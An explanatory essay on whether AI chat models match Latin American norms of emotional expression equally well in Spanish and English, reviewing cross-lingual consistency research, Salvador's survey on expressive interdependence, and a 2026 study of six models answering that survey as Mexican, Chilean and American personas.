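# Whether language models fit Latin American culture as well in Spanish as in English

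## What it would mean for the Spanish and English versions to match

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies build chat assistants on such models and offer them around the world. These companies shape an assistant's manners, refusals and emotional tone mostly with English data, then use the same model in Spanish. For users in Latin America, this raises the separate questions of whether the assistant behaves in Spanish as it does in English and whether its behavior suits the place where they live. An April 2026 study found that the six models it tested came closer to Latin American norms of emotional expression in English than in Spanish. How serious this is depends on what the Spanish and English versions should have in common.

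### One model, two languages

The "Spanish version" and "English version" of ChatGPT or Claude are usually the same model. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, write their equations for two language models but note that in practice these are one model prompted in two languages. The difference is the prompt language, the language in which someone addresses the model. Anthropic's *How to use Claude in your preferred language* lists Spanish (Latin America) and Spanish (Spain) as separate interface languages, but Claude replies in the language the user writes in, whatever the setting. There are exceptions. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes a pilot of a localized ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods.

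The developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text to predict the next fragment. At this stage the model can continue a text fluently, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training then teaches it to act as an assistant, follow instructions and refuse some requests.

Much of post-training is preference tuning. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, a rater picks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer raters pick. People cannot rate millions of answers, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers as the raters would. Commonly, if r is an answer's score, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a wide gap makes the rater almost certain to prefer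 the higher-scoring one. The developer fits the scores to the raters' choices, then trains the assistant to write answers that score high. Some developers replace the human raters with a model. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes training in which AI feedback, based on a written set of principles, selects the more harmless answer. TDWI's *Constitutional AI* (2026) explains that the model writes pairs of answers and a separate model judges each pair.

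This procedure doesn't guarantee that what a model learns in English holds in Spanish. A reward model can score Spanish answers too, but if nearly all the raters read English, its scores reflect what those raters found tactful or cold. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, names feedback from predominantly English-speaking raters as one possible source of differences between languages. hilaryan (2026), in *One Model, Many Personalities*, summarises research Anthropic published in July 2026, which found that Claude leaned towards warmth and reassurance in Hindi, and towards rigour and challenging the user's assumptions in English and Russian.

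### The same answer, the same safety, the same fit

In the simplest sense, the Spanish and English versions match if the model gives the same answer in both languages. Researchers call this cross-lingual consistency. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a framework for testing models on Asian cultures, defines it without regard to correctness, so two identical wrong answers are perfectly consistent. Liu and colleagues define consistency mathematically using a round trip. They translate a Spanish prompt into English, have the model answer in English, and translate the answer back into Spanish. Repeating this gives a probability distribution over Spanish answers, and asking the model directly in Spanish gives another. The model is consistent on that prompt if the divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, is no larger than a small tolerance ε. The same must hold for a round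 trip that starts in English, so neither language serves as the standard for the other. The definition allows for some rescaling because translating twice blurs the answers.

Matching could also mean the same standard of safety. If the model refuses to help with a poisoning or detects a suicidal remark in one language, it should do the same in the other. The answers sometimes need to differ, since a United States crisis number is of little use to someone in Puebla. In Baluta's test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six languages, replies to a prompt about emotional support shared a framework in every language: listen, don't minimise, ask directly about self-harm, and recommend professional help. Only the German replies added a helpline that the reader could call. This is a single observation from one prompt and one model, with Baluta as the sole assessor, but a comparison of refusals alone would have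 missed the difference.

The two versions could also match in cultural fit, meaning how closely a model's answers match the measured norms of a given population. If the people writing in English live in Ohio and the people writing in Spanish live in Mexico, equally good fit may well require different answers in the two languages. A correct and harmless reply can still leave out the user's culture. When Baluta asked in Romanian how to honour an elderly relative who had died, Claude gave sensible advice that read like a good translation of an English template and mentioned none of the Orthodox mourning customs a Romanian would expect.

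An invented case shows how far these can come apart. A woman in Guadalajara tells the assistant that her younger brother has failed his university entrance exam, that the whole family is upset, and that he says he sees no point in going on. She sends the message once in Spanish and once in English. Suppose also that a survey had found that most Mexicans in her position would want a reply that treats the failure as something the family carries together. (The survey is as imaginary as the woman.)

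Suppose both replies kindly tell her that the exam is her brother's own affair and that she shouldn't take it on herself. Both also urge her to ask him whether he is thinking of harming himself, and give a Mexican helpline. The model then passes on consistency and safety but fails on fit in both languages. Suppose instead that the Spanish reply talks warmly about standing by him as a family but doesn't address the remark about seeing no point in going on, while the English reply still does. The Spanish reply now fits better but fails on safety. In a third case, the two replies differ a good deal in wording and emphasis, but both suit a Mexican family and both respond to the warning sign. A strict test of sameness would give that pair a lower score, though the differences don't seem to harm anyone.

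### Consistency, accuracy and the stated persona

The imaginary woman lives in Mexico whichever language she writes in. Researchers can include such a fact in a test with a country label, which states where the user or an imagined speaker comes from. They can also use a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a described person, such as a Mexican citizen living in Mexico.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) studies what happens when that fact and the prompt language imply different answers. Its opening example is a British user who asks an everyday question about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. The paper writes M(u, x, l) for the model's answer to user u, who asks question x in language l. The model is inconsistent if its answers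 to the same user and question, M(u, x, l₁) and M(u, x, l₂), differ in meaning for some pair of languages. The paper also proposes a training method to reduce this inconsistency, but its distinctions are useful on their own.

A model can have the same accuracy, or share of correct answers, in two languages and still be inconsistent between them. Resck and colleagues imagine a model that scores 60% in both languages but fails on entirely different questions in each. Out of a hundred questions, it would answer only twenty correctly in both languages and the other eighty correctly in just one. This is a reason to be careful with the figures that companies publish. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* puts the Spanish score of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at 98.2% of its English score. That is a good sign of competence, but it doesn't show that the model gets the same questions right in both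 languages, and it doesn't measure whether a consoling message sounds right in Guadalajara.

Adherence to the stated persona is separate from consistency. A model that gives a user from Mexico the typical United States answer in every language is consistent, but its answer doesn't reflect where the user is from. If it gives the Mexican answer only when the prompt is in Spanish, it adheres to the persona in that language and fails in the others. Resck and colleagues measured adherence on multiple-choice questions about everyday life, with personas from eight countries. Three open-weight models chose the answer that belonged to the persona's country 42%, 50% and 58% of the time, and the largest, with 27 billion parameters, did best. Stating a nationality therefore often fails to produce the matching answer, at least in models of this size.

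The formal definition concerns who the user is, but the prompt tells the model "You are a person from Mexico". A model could be good at impersonating a Mexican without being good at helping one, or the reverse, so the distinction matters for reading other tests too.

### Whether the answers ought to be the same

Researchers have argued about this most concretely in medicine. For *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (September 2026), Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States: 170 medical professionals, 121 specialists in natural language processing (the field that builds language models) and 57 anthropologists. Respondents could answer in English, German or Spanish. The researchers explained that automated systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages, and asked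 which of two opinions respondents would sooner support. One was that the language of the question should have no influence, because the answer should rest only on current science. The other was that language is part of cultural identity, which brings its own concepts of illness and healing, so the answer should refer to the medical practices of the culture the language belongs to.

The anthropologists clearly favored adaptation. Averaged over the three countries, only 19% chose consistency. The other two professions were more evenly split, with 61% of the language-processing specialists and 54% of the medical professionals choosing consistency. The medical average combines 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Of the six groups in those two professions, only the German medical professionals differed from an even split by more than chance would explain.

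These numbers come from a forced choice that doesn't separate an answer's content from the way it is communicated. Many respondents seem to have noticed this problem. The most common view, expressed in 13 of the 44 substantive comments, was that the medical content should stay fixed while the way of communicating it may adapt. Another eight objected that a language is not a culture. The sample also includes no one recruited in Latin America, and the opinions of doctors in Spain are a poor substitute. Models could not fill the gap either. When Bui and colleagues gave eleven open-weight models persona prompts for the same professions and countries, the models chose consistency 80% of the time as language-processing specialists and 84% as medical professionals, well above the rates among real people.

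The first argument for uniform behaviour is reliability. A bilingual user who asks twice and gets two answers can't tell which to trust, and a user who reads only Spanish never finds out that there was another answer. Sometimes the difference is plainly harmful. Bui and colleagues cite work by Xu and Hu, who gave mental health tasks to GPT-4o and Qwen3 in Chinese and in English. When prompted in Chinese, the models made more stigmatising judgements and underestimated the severity of depression, which would be hard to defend as cultural sensitivity. The prompt language is also weak evidence about the user. In Bui and colleagues' examples, a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, so a model that adapts to "Spanish" must adapt to one of them or to a blend.

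This argument leaves open whose answer everyone should get. Liu and colleagues' definition treats the two languages alike, but common practice favours one. Bui and colleagues found that most multilingual medical benchmarks are made by translating questions and answers from a single high-resource language (one with plenty of text to train on), often English, and that they count departures from the original answer as errors. A developer who aims for consistency on tests like these will push a model's Spanish answers towards the English ones, whether or not the English answer suits a reader in Lima.

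Defenders of adaptation can cite cases where answers ought to differ. Doctors in the United States and the German-speaking countries draw on much the same research about osteoporotic fractures, but US guidelines assess risk with bone density and a calculator of about ten variables, while the German-speaking countries use a tool with more than fifty. Dey and colleagues reported in 2025 that a chatbot for Indian women lost marks on a health benchmark partly because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States. After workshops with citizens and health professionals across Latin America, Peters and colleagues argued that appropriate advice has to account for the family's part in decisions, cost, infrastructure and distance, as well as language. But no one has tested whether patients do better with adapted or uniform answers, so both sides are relying on what seems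 plausible.

OpenAI's stated policy resembles the respondents' most common comment. The company wrote in February 2026 that localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and that its red lines on severe harms hold everywhere. In October it revised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found the red-line principles unchanged, while *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports a new default on following relevant social norms. Separating tone from substance is workable for drug doses and election dates, but much harder for the failed exam. Whether the assistant treats the failure as the brother's own business or the family's could be seen as a matter of tone, but it is also most of the reply's substance.

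Resck and colleagues call for consistency only when the model has an explicit persona to go by. Without one, they accept that adapting to the prompt language is often appropriate, and they warn that consistency training could be misused to impose one culture's answers on every language. Naming a country in the prompt removes much of the disagreement between advocates of consistency and advocates of adaptation. If a user says she is writing from Mexico, both should want an answer that suits Mexico, whichever language she uses. Both would therefore have reason to object if the answer suited Mexico better in English than in Spanish. Advocates of consistency would object to any difference between the languages, while advocates of adaptation would not expect an answer adapted to Spanish to suit Mexico less well.

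## How people and six models rated the same emotions

For emotional expression, the April 2026 test of six models compared the models' answers with people's answers from a survey by Cristina Salvador, a cultural psychologist at Duke University, and seven colleagues. Salvador's team had asked people in the United States, Mexico and Chile how strongly they would show particular emotions in everyday situations. The models answered the same questions while playing people from those countries.

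### Engaging and disengaging emotions

The survey builds on *Culture and the Self* (Markus and Kitayama, 1991), which argued that people in different cultures have very different ideas of what a self is and how it relates to others. People with an independent view see themselves as separate from others and put their own goals first, while those with an interdependent view see their identity as inseparable from their family or group. Psychologists usually cite white North Americans as an example of independence and East Asians as an example of interdependence.

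Some emotions fit one view better than the other. Engaging emotions tie a person to others and include pleasant feelings such as closeness and friendliness. Guilt and shame are also engaging, because they follow from letting other people down and push a person to repair the relationship. Disengaging emotions assert a person's individuality. They include pride, self-esteem, and the anger and frustration that arise when a person fails to reach a personal goal.

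Researchers long treated open display of emotion as a mark of independence. *Emotion displays in media*, a comparison of children's storybooks, cites evidence that adults in more individualist countries approve of expressing emotion more than adults in collectivist ones do, and that a meta-analysis of 190 studies from 29 countries supported this link. Latin America fits the pattern badly, because its countries score as strongly collectivist in international surveys, yet people there are expressive. Salvador's team proposed that Latin Americans have their own form of interdependence, called expressive interdependence, in which people openly show positive, engaging emotions to build and keep relationships. In a 2024 review of cultural psychology, Kitayama and Salvador connect the idea to *simpatía*, a common term in the region for a preference for warm and pleasant interactions.

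*Emotionally Expressive Interdependence in Latin America* (Salvador, Carlier and colleagues, 2020) tested the proposal in two studies. It appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in the journal *Emotion* in 2024, so the human data are at least six years old. Study 1 had 198 participants in the United States, 197 in Mexico and 203 in Chile. All were adult citizens living in the country where they were born. The US participants, whom the researchers call European Americans, were also white and had no Hispanic ancestry.

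Participants read four short situations:

- they had succeeded in an exam or assignment
- they had done poorly on an important one
- something good had happened to their friends or family
- something bad had happened to their friends or family

For each situation, they rated how strongly they would express each of 12 emotions through gestures or facial expressions while discussing the situation with friends and family, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very strongly). Eight were the engaging and disengaging emotions described above. The other four were calm, happy, elated and unhappy.

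Latin Americans were more expressive overall than European Americans. They also expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, while European Americans did the reverse. Both groups expressed positive emotions more than negative ones.

The pattern differs between positive and negative emotions. Both groups said they would show engaging positive emotions, such as friendliness and closeness, more than disengaging ones, such as pride, and this gap was wider among Latin Americans. For negative emotions, both groups favored disengaging ones, such as anger and frustration, over engaging ones, such as guilt and shame, and the gap was wider among European Americans. European Americans favored disengaging emotions overall only because their gap for negative emotions was larger than their gap for positive ones.

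The Latin American tendency to show friendliness and closeness was strongest when something bad had happened to someone else, and the European American tendency to show pride was strongest when something good had happened to the person answering. These results are probably the best evidence for expressive interdependence, since a general liking for strong feelings would not explain why Latin Americans show more warmth when a friend is in trouble.

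Study 2 repeated the questionnaire with about 550 Colombians, European Americans and Japanese, according to the University of Michigan's *Emotional expression is about fostering connections, not asserting individuality* (2023). The Colombians and the Americans gave much the same pattern as before. The Japanese were the least expressive, and they leaned towards guilt and shame, while the Colombians leaned towards closeness and friendliness. Both the Japanese and the Colombians favored engaging emotions, so treating "collectivist" cultures as one type would miss most of the differences between them.

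### How good a yardstick the survey is

These are reports of what people think they would do, and nobody observed their actual behavior. Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues warn in *Varieties of Interdependence and the Emergence of the Modern West* (2022) that people's access to their own habits is "imperfect at best, and often negligible." Five of that paper's six authors also worked on the survey. Asking about concrete situations, as the survey did, probably helps. Science News' *Latin America defies cultural theories based on East-West comparisons* contrasts this approach with that of a rival team led by Vignoles, which asked respondents explicit questions.

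A rating of how strongly someone would show an emotion also doesn't measure how strongly they would feel it. *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?* (Yeung, Lun and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people felt emotions with how often they expressed them, first among 12,549 people in 48 nations and then among 19,690 in 65. People tended to hold back negative emotions. The size of the gap varied with social trust, the quality and fairness of institutions, and human development, but not with individualism or collectivism. These results don't conflict with Salvador's, which concern the strength of expression rather than its frequency. But they make it risky to attribute every difference between Mexico and the United States to collectivism, because the two countries also differ in wealth and institutions.

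The Americans were older on average (37.4 years) than the Mexicans (26.5) and the Chileans (24.5). Salvador's team checked whether age, social class or the region where people grew up affected the answers and found no systematic differences. But the Chilean ages clustered tightly around the average, so the survey provides little evidence about Chileans around sixty.

It also treats each country as a unit. A Mexican average covers both Monterrey and rural Oaxaca, and nobody has shown that the same norms hold in Peru or Guatemala. The American comparison group includes only white people. This matters because Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier pooled earlier studies in *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* and found European Americans no more individualistic than African Americans.

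Applying this measure to Spain would also be a mistake. Kitayama and Salvador describe work by Uskul and colleagues in which Mediterranean participants, including Spaniards, reported disengaging emotions about as intense, relative to engaging ones, as those reported by Westerners such as Americans and Britons. They suggest that in cultures that prize honor, showing pride or anger may win a person esteem and a place in the community. If so, pride doesn't signal independence everywhere, and the label "disengaging" describes some cultures better than others.

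Researchers still disagree about how independent Latin Americans are. Krys and colleagues concluded in 2022 that they are at least as independent as Westerners, because they score as high or higher on measures such as self-uniqueness. Kitayama, Salvador and colleagues replied that the same behavior can serve different purposes, and that Latin Americans express emotion in order to connect. Their main evidence was Salvador's own survey, which recorded which emotions people say they express but did not directly test why they express them.

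A later experiment comes closer to such a test, though for a different behavior. Salvador (2025) reports in *Self-Enhancement in Latin America* that people in Ecuador rated themselves more favorably when prompted to think about interdependence than when prompted to think about independence. European Americans did not show this pattern. A similar experiment on emotional expression would help answer the question.

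Most of this argument can be set aside when testing a language model. If Mexicans say they would show a worried friend more warmth than Americans say they would, a model playing a Mexican should answer as Mexicans do, whatever the reason for the difference. The doubts about self-report, age and national averages still matter, because they affect the numbers the model's answers are compared with.

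### The same questionnaire for six models

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gave the questionnaire to DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Microsoft's Phi 4, Mistral 7B Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and a small OpenAI model. The team, which includes Salvador, also reran its own statistical tests on the human data, and all the human findings held up.

The paper mostly calls the OpenAI model GPT, but names it as 4o-mini in the main text and o4-mini in the appendix, which are different products. The model seems more likely to be o4-mini, because the appendix describes a reasoning model that accepts only the default temperature, and the main text cites the documentation of OpenAI's o1, which is also a reasoning model. Newer models have since superseded all six, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues caution that newer versions might give different results.

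Each prompt told the model to imagine being a human capable of feeling emotions, described a persona and a situation, and asked for a rating of one emotion from 1 to 6. The personas matched the survey's recruitment criteria. The Mexican persona, for example, was a Mexican citizen born and living in Mexico. Like other persona tests, this one measures how well a model plays a person from a given country. As in the human study, the prompts were in Spanish for the Mexican and Chilean personas and in English for the US persona. Four situations and 12 emotions made 48 prompts per persona. The researchers ran each prompt 190 times on each model, for a total of 164,160 answers across three personas and six models.

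They chose a sample size of 190 after a check on a single prompt. They collected 300 answers from each model except Qwen, drew pairs of random samples from that pool, and looked for the sample size at which no pair differed significantly. This check seems weak, because two samples from the same pool should differ only by chance at any size. But 190 is close to the number of people in each human group, and the choice seems harmless.

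To compare two sets of ratings, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every rating in one set with every rating in the other and counts how often the first is higher, with a tie counting as half. Suppose one set is 5, 5, 6 and the other is 4, 5, 5. Of the nine pairs, the first set is higher in five and ties in four, which gives a score of 7. If the sets did not differ, the expected score would be 4.5. The test then works out how likely so lopsided a score would be if chance alone were at work. (With three ratings a side it would be quite likely.)

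The Mann-Whitney test shows which set of ratings tends to be higher, but not how far apart the two sets are. The team measured that gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other. Shifting is calculated as the share of ratings moved times the number of points they move. If half the people answer 4 and half answer 5, while the model always answers 5, half of the human ratings would have to move by one point, so the distance is 0.5.

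Each human finding served as a hypothesis. For each one, a model scored +1 if its answers showed a statistically significant difference in the same direction as the human data, −1 if the significant difference was in the opposite direction, and 0 if there was no significant difference.

These scores record only the direction of a difference. A model that answered 5 every time for one persona and 4 every time for another would produce a highly significant result from a difference of one point. Drawing ten thousand samples instead of 190 would also make smaller differences significant, even if the model stayed the same. The survey had used analysis of variance, a standard method that depends on people differing from one another, but this method failed on the models' answers because they also varied too little.

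### Which human patterns the models reproduced

| Finding among people | Models that matched it | No significant difference | Models that reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin Americans express engaging emotions more than disengaging ones | All six | None | None |
| European Americans express disengaging emotions more than engaging ones | None | None | All six |
| Among positive emotions, both groups favor engaging ones | All six | None | None |
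| That gap is wider for Latin Americans | None | DeepSeek | GPT, Gemini, Phi, Mistral, Qwen |
| Among negative emotions, both groups favor disengaging ones | GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Phi, Qwen | None | Mistral |
| That gap is wider for European Americans | GPT, Gemini | DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen | Phi |
| Latin Americans are more expressive overall | Mistral, Qwen | GPT | Gemini, DeepSeek, Phi |
| Both groups express positive emotions more than negative ones | All six | None | None |

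Every model correctly reproduced the Latin American preference for engaging emotions but got the European American preference for disengaging ones wrong. The models favored engaging emotions for every persona, so their correct result for Latin Americans is weak evidence of knowledge about Latin America.

Going by the individual results in the table, none of the six models outscored a hypothetical one that ignored nationality. If that model rated friendliness above pride, anger above guilt, positive emotions above negative ones, and engaging emotions above disengaging ones overall for everyone, it would match four of the eight findings, reverse one and show no difference on the other three, for a total of 3. The results in the table add up to 3 for GPT and Qwen, 2 for Gemini and DeepSeek, 1 for Mistral and 0 for Phi. The paper prints totals of 4 for Qwen and 2 for Phi, which don't match its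 own entries, and gives nine as the number of hypotheses but lists eight.

The models' ratings varied with nationality, but often in the opposite direction from people's. People in Mexico and Chile were more expressive than Americans. Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi made the American persona more expressive, GPT showed no significant difference, and only Mistral and Qwen matched the human data. For engaging emotions alone, every model except Qwen gave the American persona higher ratings than the Latin American ones.

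The models' mistake about Americans comes mostly from positive emotions. Among people, the American preference for anger over guilt outweighed the preference for friendliness over pride. In the models' answers, the preference for friendliness over pride was larger, so engaging emotions scored higher overall. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suspect a link with preference tuning, which may reward friendly, agreeable answers. The error is odd because the models' training data presumably covers Americans better than the other groups.

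The American persona answered in English and the other two in Spanish, so a higher rating for the American might reflect nationality, language, or both. In a human survey this is unavoidable and fairly harmless, since people answer in the language they live in. With a model, the researchers can vary nationality and language separately, and when they put the Latin American prompts into English, the overall match improved.

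The results for individual situations are more mixed than the totals suggest. For each situation, the team subtracted the average rating for disengaging emotions from the average for engaging ones, separately for positive and negative emotions. After succeeding in an exam, both groups said they would show more pride and self-esteem than friendliness and closeness, and the difference was larger for the Americans. In the models' ratings, the difference was larger for the Latin American personas, and Gemini and Qwen rated the American persona as showing more friendliness than pride.

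In the bad situations, however, four of the six models (GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi) correctly gave the Latin American personas the stronger lean towards closeness and friendliness in Spanish. This matches the behavior that best supported expressive interdependence, warmth towards someone in trouble, but the eight-part score doesn't count it. The models may have succeeded partly because the American persona varied so little. When it had failed an exam, every model gave the same rating to every positive emotion in all its samples, so any lean towards closeness and friendliness in the Latin American personas would be stronger.

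GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi did worse on negative emotions. When something bad had happened to friends or family, Americans in the survey leaned more strongly than Latin Americans towards anger and frustration over guilt and shame. The four models reversed the pattern, giving the Latin American personas the stronger lean. For the imaginary woman in Guadalajara whose brother has failed his exam, a model like these might get the warmth about right but misjudge how much anger a Mexican would expect to show.

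### Narrow answers that resemble each other

People from the same country disagree a good deal about how much they would show. To measure how far the models reproduced that spread, Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated the effective number of response categories:

N_eff = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that fall on point i of the six-point scale, and the sum runs over all six points. N_eff is the number of equally popular answers that would give the same spread. If every answer is 5, N_eff is 1. If answers divide evenly between 4 and 5, it is 2. If 90% are 5 and 10% are 4, the sum is about 0.33 and N_eff is about 1.4, so a rarely used answer adds little to N_eff. If answers divide evenly among all six points, N_eff is 6.

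The models' ratings generally varied less than people's. Averaged over emotions and models, N_eff was 2.79 for the US persona, 3.3 for the Mexican one and 3.23 for the Chilean one, compared with 4.94, 5.26 and 5.26 for people. Qwen varied least with the US persona, with an N_eff below 2. However, with Latin American personas, Phi and Qwen varied as much as people or more in their ratings of friendly feelings.

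This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The survey questioned 197 different Mexicans, with different families and temperaments. The model got one description of a Mexican, with no age, sex or occupation, and answered it 190 times. A person asked to guess how "a Mexican" would respond might well give the same guess each time. The narrow range of answers is a serious problem for researchers who want to replace survey participants with a model, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn against. It matters less to someone who wants one good reply, provided the model's answers are close to those Mexicans typically give.

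The team calculated correlations between sets of ratings, where 1 means that two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.72 between one model and another, and 0.47 between models and people. The models' ratings thus partly reflected which emotions people show, but they matched each other considerably more closely than they matched the ratings of the people the models were playing. When the team plotted how often each model used each point on the rating scale, all the models clustered together, well away from the human groups, except Qwen with the Latin American personas.

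The models come from American, Chinese and French companies, and some are reasoning models. Neither the company's country nor the type of model noticeably affected the results. A Chilean user who found one of these models slightly off would probably have had the same problem with another.

### More randomness and a forced choice

Models that keep giving the same answer might vary more at a higher temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into each word a model picks. At low temperature a model nearly always picks the likeliest word, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely words more often. Bhattacharyya and colleagues raised it as far as they could while still getting usable answers. They used 1.5 for DeepSeek and Gemini, but 1.0 for Phi, Mistral and Qwen, because at 1.5 more than 70% of responses from those three were unusable for not following the required format.

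Raising the temperature hardly changed the spread of answers for most models. DeepSeek's answers became slightly more varied for the Latin American personas. Qwen's became much more varied, with N_eff for the US persona rising by 3.4, but its alignment score fell by three points. Phi's score fell by one point, Mistral's rose by one, and Gemini's and DeepSeek's stayed the same. More randomness can make a model's answers more varied, but it doesn't tend to bring them closer to people's. In a separate test of Mistral at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, higher temperatures mainly made the answers wordier and left the ratings much the same.

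According to the appendix, GPT's temperature could not be changed, yet the paper reports before-and-after figures for it. Presumably these come from running the same questions twice at the same setting. GPT's score dropped by one point between the two, because its result on overall expressiveness went from no significant difference to a difference in the wrong direction. If the setting was indeed the same, a one-point change in a model's total can come from chance alone.

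In the other test, the model had to choose which of two emotions, one engaging and one disengaging, it would express more strongly. In the main experiment, it had rated each emotion separately, without being given the alternatives. The team ran all of this test in English because English prompts had given a better match for the Latin American personas.

For the Latin American personas, all six models again favored engaging emotions, from 58.7% of the time for Gemini to 96.7% for Qwen. For the American persona, every model except Gemini (45.4%) still favored them, contrary to the human data.

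However, most of the American results are close to an even split. GPT chose engaging emotions 54.8% of the time and DeepSeek 54.4%. Each persona had only 32 different questions, so if a model answered each one the same way every time, each would be worth about three percentage points, and one or two could decide whether the model counted as right or wrong. The wording may also have mattered, because models had to choose the emotion the persona would express "more strongly and appropriately," while the rating prompt had not mentioned appropriateness. A model might reasonably select friendliness as more appropriate than pride, whatever it predicted an American would do.

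In the last comparison, the models no longer role-played. Each model read a situation and an emotion and chose which of two people, for example a white American or a Chilean, would express that emotion more strongly. DeepSeek picked the Latin American 81.6% of the time, Gemini 85.7%, GPT 73.6% and Phi 53.6%, all in line with the survey. Mistral and Qwen, the only two models that got overall expressiveness right in the rating task, picked the Latin American only 14.2% and 2.4% of the time.

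Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that models may have learned that Latin Americans are more expressive, but that separate ratings don't reveal it. Their figures give this only limited support, because the language of the prompts changed along with the format. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek already got this right in the rating task when the Latin American prompts were in English, so they didn't need the new format. With English prompts in both tasks, having to choose between the two cultures helped Phi by a slim margin, but Mistral and Qwen went from right to wrong. How expressive a model rates Mexicans can evidently depend on whether it is asked to answer as a Mexican or to compare a Mexican with an American.

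## Why English prompts fitted Latin American norms better than Spanish ones

In the main run of the April 2026 study, the Mexican and Chilean personas answered in Spanish and the American persona in English. Bhattacharyya and colleagues then put the same questions to the Mexican and Chilean personas in English, left the American persona as it was, and found that all six scores rose.

| Model | Spanish, total as printed | Spanish, adding up the individual results | English, total as printed |
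|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Mistral | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The best possible score is 8. The printed Spanish totals for Phi and Qwen don't match the paper's individual results, but both models improve whether the starting point is the printed total or one based on the individual results.

A one-point change can come from chance, so Mistral's gain means little by itself. The larger gains are harder to attribute to chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of all six rising would be 1 in 64. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the models answered the same prompts and tend to give similar ratings.

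A model that ignored nationality would score 3. No model beat that score in the main run, but all except Mistral beat it with English prompts. So when prompted in English, most of the models did distinguish Latin Americans from European Americans in some of the ways found in the survey.

### Where the gains came from

All the gains came from the three findings that compare Latin Americans with European Americans, chiefly those on overall expressiveness and on the gap between friendliness and pride. Gemini reversed both of these findings in Spanish but got them right in English. Each went from −1 to +1, which accounts for Gemini's whole gain of four points. GPT also corrected its answer on the gap, and on expressiveness it went from no significant difference to the right answer, for a gain of three. Both models scored 6 in English, the highest score possible for a model that wrongly has Americans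 favoring engaging emotions, an error that new prompts for the Mexican and Chilean personas could not fix.

In Spanish, the models already ordered the emotions within the Latin American personas mostly correctly. English prompts improved the contrast between Latin Americans and Americans, but that doesn't necessarily mean they brought the Mexican persona closer to real Mexicans.

In a hypothetical case, people in Mexico give an average rating of 4.5 and people in the United States give 4.2. A model's American persona averages 4.6, while its Mexican persona averages 4.4 in Spanish and 5.2 in English. The Spanish result scores −1 because the Mexican persona is less expressive than the American one, though it is only 0.1 from the Mexican average. The English result scores +1 but is 0.7 from the Mexican average. The scores alone can't rule out that English prompts scored higher but fitted worse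 in this way. A better check would be the Wasserstein distance between the Mexican persona's ratings and Mexicans' own ratings for each prompt language.

### What the researchers think happened

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that models have better information about Latin American culture in English than in Spanish. This is plausible, since developers train these models mostly on English text, but the researchers find it notable because Spanish is also a high-resource language. They add that it may conflict with the result for Mexico in *CuLEmo* (2025), an emotion benchmark by Belay and colleagues.

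*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, discusses a study by Kharchenko and colleagues which also suggested that models may represent cultural differences in English rather than in the languages of the cultures concerned. The concern was that models would stereotype, because the English text may describe a culture from the outside. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested ten models in eleven languages, not including Spanish, and found that a cultural persona worked no better in the local language than in English.

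An outsider's view could help on the eight-part score. English-language writing about Mexico may often compare Mexicans with Americans, while Mexicans writing in Spanish for other Mexicans have little reason to mention that they are more expressive than Americans. A model that had learned only the stereotype that Latin Americans are warm and demonstrative would get the direction of several findings right, but it might still be poor at judging how much warmth suits a particular situation.

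The researchers' other suggestion is that many Latin Americans are bilingual, presumably meaning that people who know the region's norms first-hand also write in English. This seems weaker, because the survey's Mexican and Chilean participants were born and lived in those countries, whereas much of the English text by Spanish speakers probably comes from the United States.

Bilingual people may also express emotion differently in each language. *Hablo Inglés y Español*, a study of how Spanish-English bilinguals describe themselves, predicted that they would combine positive and negative emotions within one theme in Spanish but keep them apart in English. The prediction was based on earlier work by Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues, who found that Mexicans combined the two and Americans separated them. If bilinguals change in this way, their English writing would be a poor guide to how people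 express emotion in Mexico.

### Whether Spanish changed the use of the scale

Another possible explanation involves no difference in cultural knowledge. In the main run, language and persona changed together, so if a model uses the six-point scale differently in Spanish, its Mexican and American personas will answer differently even when its knowledge of both cultures is accurate.

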